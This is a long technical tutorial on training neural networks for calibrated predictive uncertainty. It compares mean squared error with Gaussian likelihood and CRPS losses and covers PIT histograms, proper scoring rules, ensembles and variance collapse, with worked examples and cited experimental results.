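# Training neural networks for calibrated predictive uncertainty: replacing mean squared error with likelihood and CRPS losses

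## What does it mean for a predicted distribution to be calibrated?

Regression means predicting a continuous quantity from inputs, such as the price of a house from its floor area and location. A neural network learns to do this from examples. An algorithm adjusts the network's parameters step by step to lower a loss, a number that grows as the predictions get worse. The usual loss is the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between prediction and target. A network trained with it outputs one number per input. If it predicts a price of 300,000 euros, a buyer cannot tell from that number whether the real price is unlikely to exceed 310,000 or could plausibly be 450,000.

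With a different loss, the same kind of network can output a predictive distribution, which is a probability distribution over the target for a given input. The network usually outputs the parameters of a standard distribution, such as the mean and variance of a Gaussian (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*).

The predicted distribution can be wide for two reasons. The first reason is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the data. In Valdenegro-Toro's example of measuring a table with a ruler, repeated readings differ slightly because the marks never line up with the edge in quite the same way. Averaging many readings can give a more accurate estimate, but Valdenegro-Toro points out that this relies on assumptions about how the errors behave and leaves the individual readings as noisy as before. The second reason is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from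 what the model has not learned. Suppose a network predicts the ruler reading from a photograph and was trained only on photographs of kitchen tables. Its prediction for a four-metre boardroom table may be off by half a metre. Training it on photographs of boardroom tables would reduce this uncertainty.

Noise can also depend on the input. Measuring a long table with a short ruler means moving the ruler several times, and each move adds error, so measurements of long tables are noisier than those of short ones. Statisticians call such noise heteroscedastic, and noise of the same size for every input homoscedastic.

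### Coverage and the probability integral transform

Predicted distributions are calibrated when their probabilities match observed frequencies. The simplest check is coverage, the fraction of observed values that fall inside a given interval of their predicted distributions. For example, the central 90% interval runs from the 5% quantile (the value below which the distribution puts 5% of its probability) to the 95% quantile, and it should contain about 90% of the observed values.

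Of 1,000 such 90% intervals, about 900 should contain the target. If the test examples are independent, the standard deviation of this count is √(1000 × 0.9 × 0.1), or about 9.5, so a calibrated model's count will fall between roughly 881 and 919 in 95% of such tests. A count of 780 is more than twelve standard deviations too low. A model with that count is overconfident, because it predicted a 10% chance of a miss and missed 22% of the time.

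The count alone is not enough to identify the error, though. If the predictions are Gaussian with correct means, 780 hits imply that the predicted standard deviations are about three quarters of the correct size. But predictions with correct standard deviations would also get 780 hits if all their means were 0.85 standard deviations too high.

A finer check uses the probability integral transform (PIT), the predicted cumulative probability of the observed value. If a network predicts a Gaussian distribution for a ruler reading, with mean 150.0 cm and standard deviation 0.2 cm, an actual reading of 150.3 cm is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean and has a PIT value of 0.93. When the predicted distribution is the true one, PIT values are uniform between 0 and 1. This is because the PIT value is below 0.3 exactly when the observation is below the predicted 30% quantile, which happens 30%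 of the time, and the same holds for any other level.

So a histogram of PIT values over a test set should be flat. According to Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, a U shape often indicates that the predicted distributions are too narrow, a hump in the middle that they are too wide, and a triangle that they are biased. The two explanations of the 780 hits would therefore produce quite different histograms. The histogram also shows coverage. With 20 equal-width bins, the coverage of the central 90% interval is the fraction of PIT values in the middle 18.

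### Calibrated and useless

A flat histogram is still a weak guarantee, as Gneiting and colleagues showed with a simulation of 10,000 rounds. In each round, they drew μ from a standard normal distribution, then drew an outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. One can think of μ as the current state of the atmosphere and the outcome as tomorrow's weather. The ideal forecaster sees μ and predicts the correct distribution. The climatological forecaster ignores μ and always predicts the overall distribution of outcomes, a normal with mean 0 and variance 2. Another forecaster, based on an example by Hamill, picks at random among three wrong versions of the correct distribution: one with a mean half a unit too high, one with a mean half a unit too low, and one with a standard deviation of 1.3 instead of 1.

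| Forecaster | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width of 90% intervals | NLL | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | 1.41 | 0.56 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 | 1.75 | 0.78 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 | 1.52 | 0.61 |

The last two columns are scores, explained below, for which lower is better. All three forecasters have essentially flat PIT histograms and coverage within one percentage point of 90%. But Hamill's forecaster never issues a correct distribution, and the climatological forecaster issues the same one every day, with intervals about 40% wider than they need to be. In the table-length example, the climatological forecaster would be a network that returns the same broad range of lengths for every photograph.

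A calibrated forecast can still lack sharpness, meaning that its predictive distributions are wide. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, not on the outcomes, so it isn't enough to make a forecast good, since anyone can issue narrow intervals. Gneiting and colleagues therefore propose maximising sharpness subject to calibration.

### On average, or at each input?

The climatological forecaster passes because the check pools all rounds, so errors at different values of μ cancel. Its 90% intervals contain the outcome 98% of the time when μ is 0, but only 63% of the time when μ is 2.

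Pooled calibration can hide forecasts that are wrong in individual cases, not just vague ones. Gneiting and colleagues construct a pair of forecasts, one too narrow for a noisy case and one too wide for a quiet case, that together satisfy the PIT condition exactly but have a smaller total variance than the true distributions. Ranked by pooled calibration and sharpness, these forecasts come out ahead of the true distributions.

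*Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (Zhao, Ma and Ermon, 2020) ranks three kinds of calibration from weakest to strongest. Average calibration requires uniform PIT values over the whole population of inputs. Group calibration requires them within each of several groups chosen in advance. Individual calibration requires them at every single input. For example, a bank's model can be calibrated on average even if it overpredicts credit risk for one gender and underpredicts it for the other.

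Users would like individual calibration, but no one can verify it from data alone, because each input usually appears only once in a dataset and one observation gives almost no information about the distribution it came from. Zhao and colleagues prove this for forecasters that always return the same distribution for the same input. For any test on a finite dataset, there is another data-generating process under which the forecaster is badly miscalibrated but passes the test at least as often as under the true process. They propose randomising the forecasts, but this gives a weaker guarantee, which disappears if one averages the random forecasts for an input. Other papers make assumptions about the data instead. *Distribution-Free Model-Agnostic Regression Calibration via Nonparametric Methods* (2023) is one of them, and its lower bound suggests that without any assumption, estimates of the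 quantiles at each input can converge arbitrarily slowly.

Some intermediate checks can be run in practice. *Calibration in Machine Learning Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) distinguishes consistency, which is calibration among predictions with similar stated uncertainty, from adaptivity, which is calibration among inputs with similar features. Testing either one means splitting the test set into subsets, which reduces statistical power, so the paper recommends testing average calibration separately, especially when the validation set is small.

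### Proper scoring rules

Training minimises a single number, which has to reflect both calibration and sharpness. A scoring rule computes such a number from a predictive distribution and one observed value. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005; journal version 2007) sets out the general theory. Suppose the target follows a distribution G, the model predicts F, and ℓ(F, G) is the expected loss over observations drawn from G. The rule is proper if no prediction has a lower expected loss than the true distribution, that is, if ℓ(G, G) ≤ ℓ(F, G) for every F. It is strictly proper if only the true distribution achieves the minimum. The squared distance between the observation and the mean of F is proper but not strictly proper, because every distribution with the right mean has the same expected loss.

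This matters because training pushes a network towards whatever distribution minimises the average loss. If that is not the true distribution, more data and better optimisation only bring the network closer to the wrong distribution. Two losses that look reasonable show how serious this problem can be.

Some scores favour miscalibrated predictions. One adds the predicted variance to the squared error of the predicted mean. Nothing in this score penalises a variance that is too small, so the best strategy is to predict the true mean with a variance of zero, however much the outcomes vary. Another score is the probability density that the model gave to the observed value, where higher is better. If the outcomes follow a standard normal distribution, predicting exactly that distribution earns an average of 0.28. Predicting a uniform distribution between −0.5 and 0.5 earns 0.38, although it puts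 all its probability on a range that contains only 38% of the outcomes.

Taking the logarithm of the density fixes the second loss and, with a minus sign, gives the negative log-likelihood (NLL), or log score. The other main candidate is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares the predicted cumulative distribution with the observed value and needs no density. Both are strictly proper under mild conditions, and both rank the ideal forecaster first in the simulation above, where coverage did not distinguish the three forecasters.

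Gneiting and Raftery also point out that a strictly proper rule can serve directly as a training loss because, as the sample grows, the parameters that minimise the average score approach the true ones. This assumes that the model can represent the true distribution. Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, stress that forecasts rarely match the truth in practice, and two proper losses can rank imperfect forecasts differently.

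### The measures that experiments report

Most experiments report a mix of metrics computed on test data held out from training. The RMSE, the square root of the MSE, measures only the accuracy of the mean. The NLL and CRPS evaluate the whole distribution. The CRPS is in the units of the target and equals the absolute error when the prediction has no spread. The NLL is useful for comparing models on the same data, but a single value means little, since switching the target from centimetres to metres lowers it by 4.6.

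The fourth quantity is calibration error, a term that can refer to different formulas. One family compares a range of nominal quantile levels with the share of observations that fall below the corresponding predicted quantiles, then averages the gaps. Lightning UQ Box's *Evaluation of Predictive Uncertainty*, the documentation of a software library, lists both a root-mean-square and a mean-absolute version. Another family sorts predictions into bins by their stated uncertainty and compares that uncertainty with the actual error in each bin. The expected normalized calibration error (ENCE), for example, takes the gap in each bin between the root of the mean predicted variance and the RMSE, and divides it by the root of the mean predicted variance.

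Papers use the name "expected calibration error" for measures from both families. Zhao and colleagues use it for a quantile-based quantity, while *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping* (2026) uses it for a binned comparison of uncertainty and error. The name comes from classification, where the formula compares a classifier's confidence with its accuracy. The two families can give very different values. For Gaussian predictions with correct means and standard deviations that are all 10% too small, the mean absolute calibration error is about 0.017 and the ENCE is about 0.11. A quantile-based measure can even miss a problem entirely. The forecast that was too narrow in the noisy case and too wide in the quiet one has a quantile error of exactly zero, but binning by stated uncertainty reveals the miscalibration.

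In *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)calibration*, Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2026) tested how often such measures agree. They trained small ensembles of networks on 16 real and 10 synthetic datasets and ranked the datasets by each of 13 measures. The proper scores largely agreed with one another, as did most of the measures based on thresholds and bins. The two groups agreed poorly with each other, and some rankings on the real data were partly reversed. Some disagreement would occur even if every measure worked perfectly, because the CRPS is higher when the target is harder to predict, even if the predictions are calibrated.

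A second comparison avoids that problem by scoring the same model on the same data before and after recalibration, which adjusts the predictive distributions using held-out data. For nearly every dataset and recalibration method, at least one measure improved while another got worse, so an author can usually report success by choosing a favorable measure.

Wibbeke and colleagues then altered artificial predictions that were calibrated by construction. When they shrank every standard deviation by 10%, the threshold-based measures almost always detected the change and the proper scores generally did not. This is weaker evidence against proper scores than it seems, because in the Gaussian case the change raises the expected CRPS by only 0.3% and the NLL by about 0.01, and the study ignored changes below 3%. A proper score includes the noise that no model can remove, so a modest error in the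 spread barely changes it. A calibration error is near zero for calibrated predictions, so the same error in the spread produces a large relative change. The two kinds of measure are best used together.

Wibbeke and colleagues recommend the ENCE as a single measure of calibration. They found that results become stable only with at least 500 to 1,000 samples. Detection was least reliable on the two smallest datasets, which had 206 and 164 samples.

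## Why does training with mean squared error give poor uncertainty estimates?

Training with squared error can teach a network only the mean of the target's distribution, because squared error is not a strictly proper scoring rule.

To see this, fix one input. Let Y be the target, m its true mean at that input, and a the network's prediction. Write a − Y as (a − m) + (m − Y), square it and take the expectation. The cross term vanishes because m − Y averages to zero, which leaves

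E[(a − Y)²] = (a − m)² + Var(Y).

The prediction affects only the first term, so the loss is lowest at a = m, the conditional mean. Textbook treatments such as *DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions* (2025) call the remaining error, Var(Y), the Bayes error, because it comes from noise that no predictor can remove. Noisier data raise the loss, but the network can't change Var(Y), so this term contributes nothing to the gradient. Two inputs with the same mean therefore have the same optimal output, even if their noise levels are very different.

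### A Gaussian with a fixed width

MSE is also a likelihood loss in disguise. For a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the NLL of an observation y is

½ log(2πσ²) + (y − μ)² / (2σ²).

If σ is the same constant for every input, the first term of the Gaussian negative log-likelihood (NLL) is constant and the second is the squared error times a constant. *Discovering uncertainty* (2025) points out that the NLL is then an increasing affine function of the MSE, so the same network minimises both. Similarly, minimising the mean absolute error is equivalent to minimising the NLL of a Laplace distribution with fixed scale.

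An MSE-trained network has an implicit predictive distribution, but its width σ is the same for every input and training doesn't determine it. Setting σ to 0.1 or 10 only rescales the gradient and leaves the best network unchanged. Prediction intervals therefore require a separate estimate of σ.

### One standard deviation for every input

After training with mean squared error, the uncertainty estimate usually comes from the residuals, the differences between targets and predictions. Stirn and Knowles (2021), in *Variational Variance*, describe fitting the mean by least squares, then setting σ² to the mean squared residual. This is the maximum-likelihood solution when the noise is constant, but they add that people often assume constant noise for convenience rather than because they believe in it.

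The table-measuring network shows the effect of this assumption. Suppose half the tables are short and half are long, and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 1 cm for short tables and 3 cm for long ones. Suppose also that the network predicts every mean perfectly. The mean squared residual is then (1 + 9)/2 = 5 cm², so the pooled standard deviation is √5 ≈ 2.24 cm, and every 90% interval extends 3.68 cm either side of the prediction.

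| | Short tables | Long tables | All tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| True standard deviation | 1 cm | 3 cm | |
| Coverage of pooled 90% intervals | 99.98% | 78% | 89% |
| Coverage of pooled 50% intervals | 87% | 38% | 63% |
| Expected NLL, pooled standard deviation | 1.82 | 2.62 | 2.22 |
| Expected NLL, correct standard deviations | 1.42 | 2.52 | 1.97 |

The intervals are more than twice as wide as they should be for short tables, and they miss 22% of the long ones. The overall coverage of 89% does not reveal either problem, because a test on 1,000 tables would find about 889 hits, well within the range expected of a calibrated model.

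Checking the 50% intervals would reveal a problem here, because a mixture of two Gaussians isn't itself Gaussian. Taking intervals from the empirical quantiles of the residuals easily fixes this, but the main problem, unequal coverage, remains. The 90% interval widens to 3.84 cm either side and covers exactly 90% of tables overall, but it still contains nearly all the short tables and only 80% of the long ones.

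*Conformal and kNN Predictive Uncertainty Quantification Algorithms in Metric Spaces* (2025) compared a method that assumes constant noise with one that adapts to the input. They performed similarly when the noise was constant. When it varied, the constant-noise method had poor worst-slice coverage (coverage in the least well covered region of the inputs), while the adaptive method stayed close to the nominal level.

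The error also raises the NLL. The pooled model's NLL is 0.26 nats per observation higher than that of the model with the two correct standard deviations (a nat is the unit of the natural logarithm), so the correct model gives the observed values about 29% more probability density, as a geometric average. Most of the gap comes from the short tables, where it is 0.40 nats, compared with 0.11 for the long ones. The MSE is 5 for both models, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

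Researchers sometimes use the recipe only to convert one loss into another. *Scaling Laws for Masked-Reconstruction Transformers on Single-Cell Transcriptomics* (2026) derives NLL values from the MSE of gene expression models by setting σ² equal to the MSE, and acknowledges that this can't capture noise that differs between genes. In a partial check, directly logged Gaussian NLL matched the derived values to within 0.016 bits. The paper rightly treats this agreement as a sign that the Gaussian assumption is self-consistent, not as independent support for it.

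### Residuals from the training set

The example assumed perfect means. Real networks fit their training data partly by fitting the noise, which makes the training residuals too small.

In linear regression, we can calculate how much the training residuals underestimate the error on new measurements. With p parameters, n training examples and noise variance σ², the expected mean squared residual is σ²(1 − p/n) on the training set and σ²(1 + p/n) on new measurements at the same inputs. With half as many parameters as examples, these are 0.5σ² and 1.5σ², so a nominal 90% interval computed from the training residuals contains only about 66% of new measurements. With as many parameters as examples, the model passes through every training point and the estimated noise variance is zero.

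No such simple formula applies to neural networks, which often have more parameters than examples. But a network that has nearly memorised its data has the same problem, and longer training makes it worse. *Towards certification* (2024), on validating networks for industrial use, describes how the training error typically keeps falling past a certain point while the test error rises.

Averaging several models doesn't stop the training error from underestimating the error on new data. *Ensemble linear interpolators* (2023) analyses linear models that each fit their own subsample of the data perfectly. In the limit of large data and many models, the training error of their average is (1 − θ)² times the expected squared error on new data, where θ is the share of the examples that each model saw. This is because a share θ of the models reproduces any given training target exactly, so only the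 others contribute to the residual. Bootstrap samples, drawn with replacement, contain about 63% of the examples, so the training error would be about 14% of the expected error on new data. For these linear models, one can correct the training error by dividing by the known factor, but no one knows the corresponding factor for a deep network.

The remedy is to use residuals from data the model didn't see. *Conditional predictive inference for stable algorithms* (2018) computes each residual from a model trained without that example, and proves that the resulting intervals are approximately valid for a large class of predictors. Intervals from training residuals generally aren't valid when the model has many parameters. Leaving out one example at a time requires one training run per example, so a held-out set is more practical for networks. This corrects the overall size of σ, but the short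 and long tables still share the same σ.

### The disagreement of an ensemble

Another common way to get a predictive variance is to train an ensemble of networks with MSE from different random starting points and use the variance of their predictions. Unlike a pooled σ, this variance changes with the input.

The spread of predictions across an ensemble trained with mean squared error captures, at best, only part of the predictive uncertainty. Every member estimates the same conditional mean, so the members differ only to the extent that the data leave that mean uncertain. With unlimited training photographs of tables, all of them would predict 150.0 cm for a certain table, and the predicted standard deviation would be zero, while actual readings would still scatter by a centimetre or more. Valdenegro-Toro therefore classes an ensemble of mean-only networks as a method for epistemic uncertainty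 alone.

If each member m of an ensemble predicts a mean μₘ and a variance σₘ², then by the law of total variance, the variance of the combined prediction is the average of the σₘ² plus the variance of the μₘ. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) identifies the first term with aleatoric uncertainty and the second with epistemic uncertainty. An MSE-trained ensemble has no σₘ², so it omits the aleatoric part, which is often the larger one. In ensembles that predict the properties of systems of atoms, *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026) found that the disagreement between members was typically smaller than the aleatoric part.

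The same paper uses the identity that, for any target value, the members' average squared error equals the squared error of the ensemble mean plus the variance of the members. The disagreement, which is this variance, therefore equals how much lower the ensemble mean's squared error is than the members' average. It can be tiny even when the ensemble mean is far from the target, if the members all make similar errors.

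Experiments have shown for a decade that training with MSE can produce overconfident predictions. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016), Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell trained five networks with MSE on a dataset of songs and their release years. The 80% intervals contained only 20% of the test observations. If the errors were Gaussian, the predicted standard deviations were about a fifth of the correct size. An ensemble trained with NLL, whose networks also output a variance, was well calibrated.

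In *Reliable Neural Networks for Regression Uncertainty Estimation*, Tohme, Vanslette and Youcef-Toumi (2021) repeated the comparison on nine standard datasets, again with five networks per ensemble. They computed intervals at levels from 10% to 90% and reported an expected calibration error based on the gap between nominal and observed coverage. An ensemble whose intervals contained no observations would score at most 0.5.

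| Dataset | Examples | Calibration error, MSE ensemble | Calibration error, NLL ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht | 308 | 0.408 | 0.138 |
| Boston housing | 506 | 0.301 | 0.044 |
| Energy | 768 | 0.351 | 0.021 |
| Concrete | 1,030 | 0.389 | 0.042 |
| Wine | 1,599 | 0.394 | 0.029 |
| Kin8nm | 8,192 | 0.315 | 0.025 |
| Power plant | 9,568 | 0.393 | 0.011 |
| Naval propulsion | 11,934 | 0.356 | 0.058 |
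| Protein | 45,730 | 0.394 | 0.022 |

The MSE ensembles were overconfident on every dataset. On the energy data, for example, their 40% intervals contained about 10% of the observations. The NLL ensembles had errors between 3 and 36 times smaller, with the weakest result on the smallest dataset.

These were small networks with one hidden layer, but Young and Keshav (2026) found the same pattern in a realistic application in *Calibrated Uncertainty for Wall-to-Wall Biomass Mapping with Neural Processes*. They predicted forest biomass density in a region of Colombia from satellite data. They trained ensembles of five networks with either MSE or Gaussian NLL, and repeated the experiment with ten random seeds.

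| | MSE ensemble | NLL ensemble | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage within 1 standard deviation | 41.8% | 71.4% | 68.3% |
| Coverage within 2 standard deviations | 69.8% | 90.5% | 95.4% |
| Coverage within 3 standard deviations | 82.3% | 96.5% | 99.7% |
| Standard deviation of z-scores | 10.26 | 1.76 | 1 |
| R² (log scale) | 0.712 | 0.734 | 1 |
| Training time | 928 s | 1,435 s | |

A z-score is the error divided by the predicted standard deviation. If the MSE ensemble's standard deviations had all been ten times too small, about 8% of the observations would have been within one standard deviation of the prediction, but 42% were. So the value of 10.26 must come largely from a minority of cases in which the five networks happened to agree closely and were wrong. The difference in R², the share of variance explained, is well within the variation between seeds, so improving the uncertainty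 estimates did not visibly reduce accuracy. The NLL ensemble was still overconfident in the tails.

The spread of predictions across a random forest's trees had the same flaw in this study. Only 19% of observations were within one standard deviation of the forest's prediction, although Young and Keshav describe this spread as the standard way to quantify uncertainty in operational biomass maps.

The choice of loss affects calibration even in ensembles that already learn some uncertainty. *How to Train a Shallow Ensemble* (2026) trained models of atomic systems with an NLL loss on energies and either an MSE or an NLL loss on forces. The models trained with NLL on forces were better calibrated overall on all five datasets.

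### Squared error on sampled predictions

Some models express uncertainty by sampling. For example, a large language model can answer the same numerical question many times, and its answers form a distribution. Training such a model by applying the squared error to each sample collapses this distribution toward a single value.

Let Ŷ be a sampled prediction, drawn independently of the target Y for a given input. The difference Ŷ − Y has mean E[Ŷ] − E[Y] and variance Var(Ŷ) + Var(Y), so

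E[(Ŷ − Y)²] = Var(Ŷ) + Var(Y) + (E[Ŷ] − E[Y])².

Any spread in the predictions adds to the expected loss. A model that samples from the true distribution has an expected loss of 2 Var(Y), twice that of a model that always returns the mean. For the long tables, which have 3 cm of noise, the expected losses are 18 cm² and 9 cm². The penalty also applies to spread that reflects model uncertainty, so the loss favours collapse to a single value even when the target isn't noisy. The same effect makes weather models trained with MSE produce blurred forecast fields.

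Park, Chae and colleagues (2026) observed this collapse in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter language model to predict quantities such as the running time of code or the solubility of molecules. During reinforcement learning, the model generated 12 answers per question and received a reward for each. One version used each answer's negative squared error as its reward, and another used the CRPS to score the 12 answers together.

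The squared-error reward gave a smaller average spread than ordinary supervised fine-tuning on all five datasets. The standard deviation of the answers fell from 0.219 to 0.056 for the lipophilicity of molecules, and from 0.014 to 0.001 milliseconds for running times. For memory use, it fell from 2,070 to 0.002 bytes, so the model gave practically the same answer every time. It fell only slightly for solubility, from 0.171 to 0.157.

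Park and colleagues then rescaled every model's variances with the same recalibration procedure and measured how far the coverage of 90% intervals was from 90%. Averaged over the datasets, the error was 0.42 with the squared-error reward, 0.15 with supervised fine-tuning and 0.03 with the CRPS reward. Rescaling probably can't fix the collapsed model because multiplying a spread of nearly zero by a common factor doesn't restore the differences between easy and hard inputs.

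### What squared error does well

MSE is still a reasonable way to estimate the mean. The decomposition at the start of the section assumes only that the target has finite variance, so the conditional mean minimises the MSE even when the noise is skewed or its variance changes with the input. The gradient with respect to the prediction μ is 2(μ − y), which contains no variance estimate that could distort it.

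MSE can use data inefficiently, though, because it weights all observations equally, however noisy they are. Suppose a model estimates one common mean from n observations, half with a noise standard deviation of 1 and half with 3. The plain average, which minimises the MSE, has variance 5/n. Weighting each observation by the inverse of its noise variance reduces this to 1.8/n, so the weighted estimate needs 36% as much data for the same precision. Learning the noise level can therefore improve the estimated mean as well. *Halo* (2026) reports that time-series forecasting networks made better point forecasts when they learned both a location and a scale.

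These weights help only if the variance estimates are good, and a network has to learn the variance while it is still learning the mean. *Cooperative Variance Estimation and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) found that, on image regression tasks, ensembles trained with the plain Gaussian NLL performed substantially worse than those trained with a modified version of the loss. The ensembles trained with the plain loss tended to overfit the noise and underfit the mean.

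## How does a likelihood loss teach a network to predict its own spread?

Training data contain targets but not noise levels, so a network has no labels for its spread. A likelihood loss scores the whole predicted distribution against each target, so the network also learns how large its errors tend to be.

The basic design dates from 1994, when Nix and Weigend, in *Learning Local Error Bars for Nonlinear Regression*, gave a network two outputs: the mean μ(x) of a Gaussian and its variance σ²(x). Such a model is a mean-variance network. Its loss is the Gaussian NLL introduced above,

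L = ½ log(2πσ²) + (y − μ)² / (2σ²),

except that σ² now depends on the input, so the log term is no longer constant. A larger variance makes a big error cheaper through the squared-error term, but it costs something at every input through the log term.

A network's raw output z can be negative and a variance cannot. Nix and Weigend used exp(z) as the variance, which makes z the log-variance. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, used the softplus function log(1 + exp(z)) and added a minimum of 10⁻⁶. Softplus grows only linearly for large z, so a raw output of 10 gives a variance of about 10, where the exponential gives 22,026. One training loop looks like this:

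```
for each batch (x, y):
    h    = hidden_layers(x)
    mu   = linear_mean(h)
    var  = softplus(linear_var(h)) + 1e-6
    loss = average of 0.5*log(var) + (y - mu)^2 / (2*var)
    take one gradient step on loss
```

The code drops the constant ½ log 2π, which does not affect the gradient. After training, the central 90% interval for an input runs from μ − 1.645σ to μ + 1.645σ.

Nix and Weigend gave the variance output its own hidden layer, fed by both the inputs and the hidden units that compute the mean. Without this layer, the network has to estimate the variance from features it learned for the mean, and in their experience the results were worse.

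### What the gradients do

Differentiating the loss gives

∂L/∂μ = (μ − y) / σ²

∂L/∂σ² = (σ² − (y − μ)²) / (2σ⁴).

If the network outputs the log-variance z = log σ², the gradient of the loss with respect to z is ∂L/∂z = ½(1 − (y − μ)²/σ²). Gradient descent therefore widens the distribution when |y − μ| is larger than σ and narrows it when |y − μ| is smaller. For a single observation with a fixed mean, the loss is lowest when σ = |y − μ|.

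With many observations at the same input, the average gradient is zero when σ² equals the average squared error. Real datasets rarely repeat an input, but a network gives similar outputs for similar inputs, so it learns a local average of the squared error. Nix and Weigend describe the variance update as equivalent to training a separate network to predict the squared errors.

Suppose the network predicts μ = 150 cm and σ = 1 cm for a long table with a noise level of 3 cm, and the reading is 153 cm. The loss is 0.92 + 9/2 = 5.42. Its gradient is −3 for μ and ½(1 − 9) = −4 for z = log σ². A step with learning rate 0.1, applied directly to the outputs for simplicity, moves μ to 150.3 and z from 0 to 0.4, which raises σ to 1.22 cm. The loss for this reading falls to 3.56.

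If the true mean is 150 cm, readings above and below it push μ in opposite directions and cancel. The pushes on z cancel only when σ reaches 3 cm. At that width, a reading of 153 cm has no effect on z, and its gradient for μ is only −0.33, a ninth of its value at σ = 1 cm. Dividing by σ² gives noisy observations less weight, but *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2022) shows that it can also stall the learning of the mean.

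Nix and Weigend tested their method on 1,000 examples from a known curve, with a noise variance that ranged from 0.02 to 1.02 depending on the input. Of 100,000 new observations, 67.0% were within one predicted standard deviation of the predicted mean and 94.6% within two. Exact Gaussian errors would give 68.3% and 95.4%. The average NLL was 0.462, close to the 0.441 obtained with the true curve and variance. A network trained with squared error and given one pooled variance scored 0.882.

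### A loss with no lower limit

If the predicted mean hits a training target exactly, the squared-error term is zero whatever the variance, and only ½ log(2πσ²) remains. The loss for that point is 0.92 at σ = 1, −1.38 at σ = 0.1 and −3.69 at σ = 0.01, and it falls by another 2.3 with each further tenfold reduction in σ, without limit. One such point is enough to send the total loss towards minus infinity, because the network can keep sensible variances everywhere else.

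Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression*, prove that unregularised mean-variance regression has no finite solution when the mean and variance can be arbitrary functions. Large networks come close to this case because they can fit every training point, including its noise. Better optimisation makes the outcome worse because this overfitting lowers the training loss.

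A milder version of the problem affects networks that fit only part of the noise. Their training residuals are too small, as in the linear regression example above, so they learn variances that are too small.

In *Regression with Input-Dependent Noise* (1996), Bishop and Qazaz generated 100 datasets of ten points each and fitted a flexible curve and a flexible noise variance to each. Some curves passed so close to a training point that the variance there collapsed, which produced enormous losses on the other datasets. Even after they left out the most extreme values, the average NLL was 17.1. A Bayesian version, which estimated the noise while averaging over the plausible curves instead of using only the best one, scored 1.38. Both versions used the same penalties on large weights, so the improvement came from the averaging.

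Practitioners have several ways to keep the variance away from zero.

A minimum variance, or floor, keeps the loss bounded below, but a tiny floor does little for calibration. With a floor of 10⁻⁶, σ can still shrink to 0.001. If the targets have unit variance, a new observation 0.1 away from the predicted mean then has a loss of about 5,000. A floor works better when it reflects the measurement process. Nix and Weigend applied their method to laser intensities recorded with a rounding error of up to 0.5, and set the minimum variance to 0.5² = 0.25.

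An L2 penalty on the weights, which corresponds to a Gaussian prior, discourages extreme functions. Wong-Toi and colleagues show that the mean and the variance both need one. If only the mean is penalized, its smooth curve can still pass exactly through one training point, and the variance can collapse there. If only the variance is penalized, the mean can pass through every training point, and the penalty doesn't stop the variance from being equally tiny everywhere, because a constant function is perfectly smooth.

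The regularisation strengths are hard to tune. Regularising the mean too strongly flattens the fitted curve, and the network then treats real structure as noise. In their experiments, Wong-Toi and colleagues found sharp transitions between overfitting and underfitting, with a fairly narrow range of good settings between them and large differences between repeated runs. Their theory suggests searching along a single line of settings instead of a two-dimensional grid.

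Nix and Weigend first trained the mean on half the data with squared error, then froze it and trained the variance on the other half, where fitting the mean had not shrunk the residuals. Finally, they trained everything together with the full loss. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2026) revisits this idea for modern networks that fit their training data perfectly. It argues that fitting the variance on data not used to fit the mean limits variance collapse directly, whereas regularisation requires tuning that is often impractical for large models.

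**Early stopping.** Training can stop when the loss on a validation set stops improving, but the best stopping point can differ between noisy and quiet inputs. In *Revisiting Tabular Deep Regression*, Rudenko, Bulgakov and colleagues (2026) trained a network with a quantile loss, which also lets the spread vary with the input. On synthetic data, they found that the network began to overfit the noisy region before it had finished learning the quiet one. The effect was small on their seven largest real datasets, where choosing a separate stopping point for each of ten noise levels lowered the RMSE by a median of 0.11%.

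### Skewed and two-peaked targets

A Gaussian output can learn only a mean and a variance. If the true distribution at some input has mean m and variance v, the expected loss is

½ log(2πσ²) + (v + (m − μ)²) / (2σ²),

which is lowest at μ = m and σ² = v whatever the shape of the distribution. The network therefore learns the right mean and variance, and the probabilities it computes from them can be badly wrong.

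Suppose rainfall on wet days follows an exponential distribution with a mean, and therefore a standard deviation, of 1 cm. The best-fitting Gaussian puts 16% of its probability on negative rainfall. Its 99% quantile is 3.33 cm, but 3.6% of wet days exceed that, more than three times the predicted 1%. Checking the coverage of the central 90% interval wouldn't reveal these errors, because the interval contains 93% of wet days.

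Fitting a Gaussian to a distribution with two peaks causes a different error. Suppose a photograph leaves the scale unclear, so the table is equally likely to be 120 cm or 180 cm long, and readings have 3 cm of noise. The best Gaussian has a mean of 150 cm and a standard deviation of about 30 cm. Its central 50% interval runs from 130 to 170 cm and contains fewer than one reading in a thousand.

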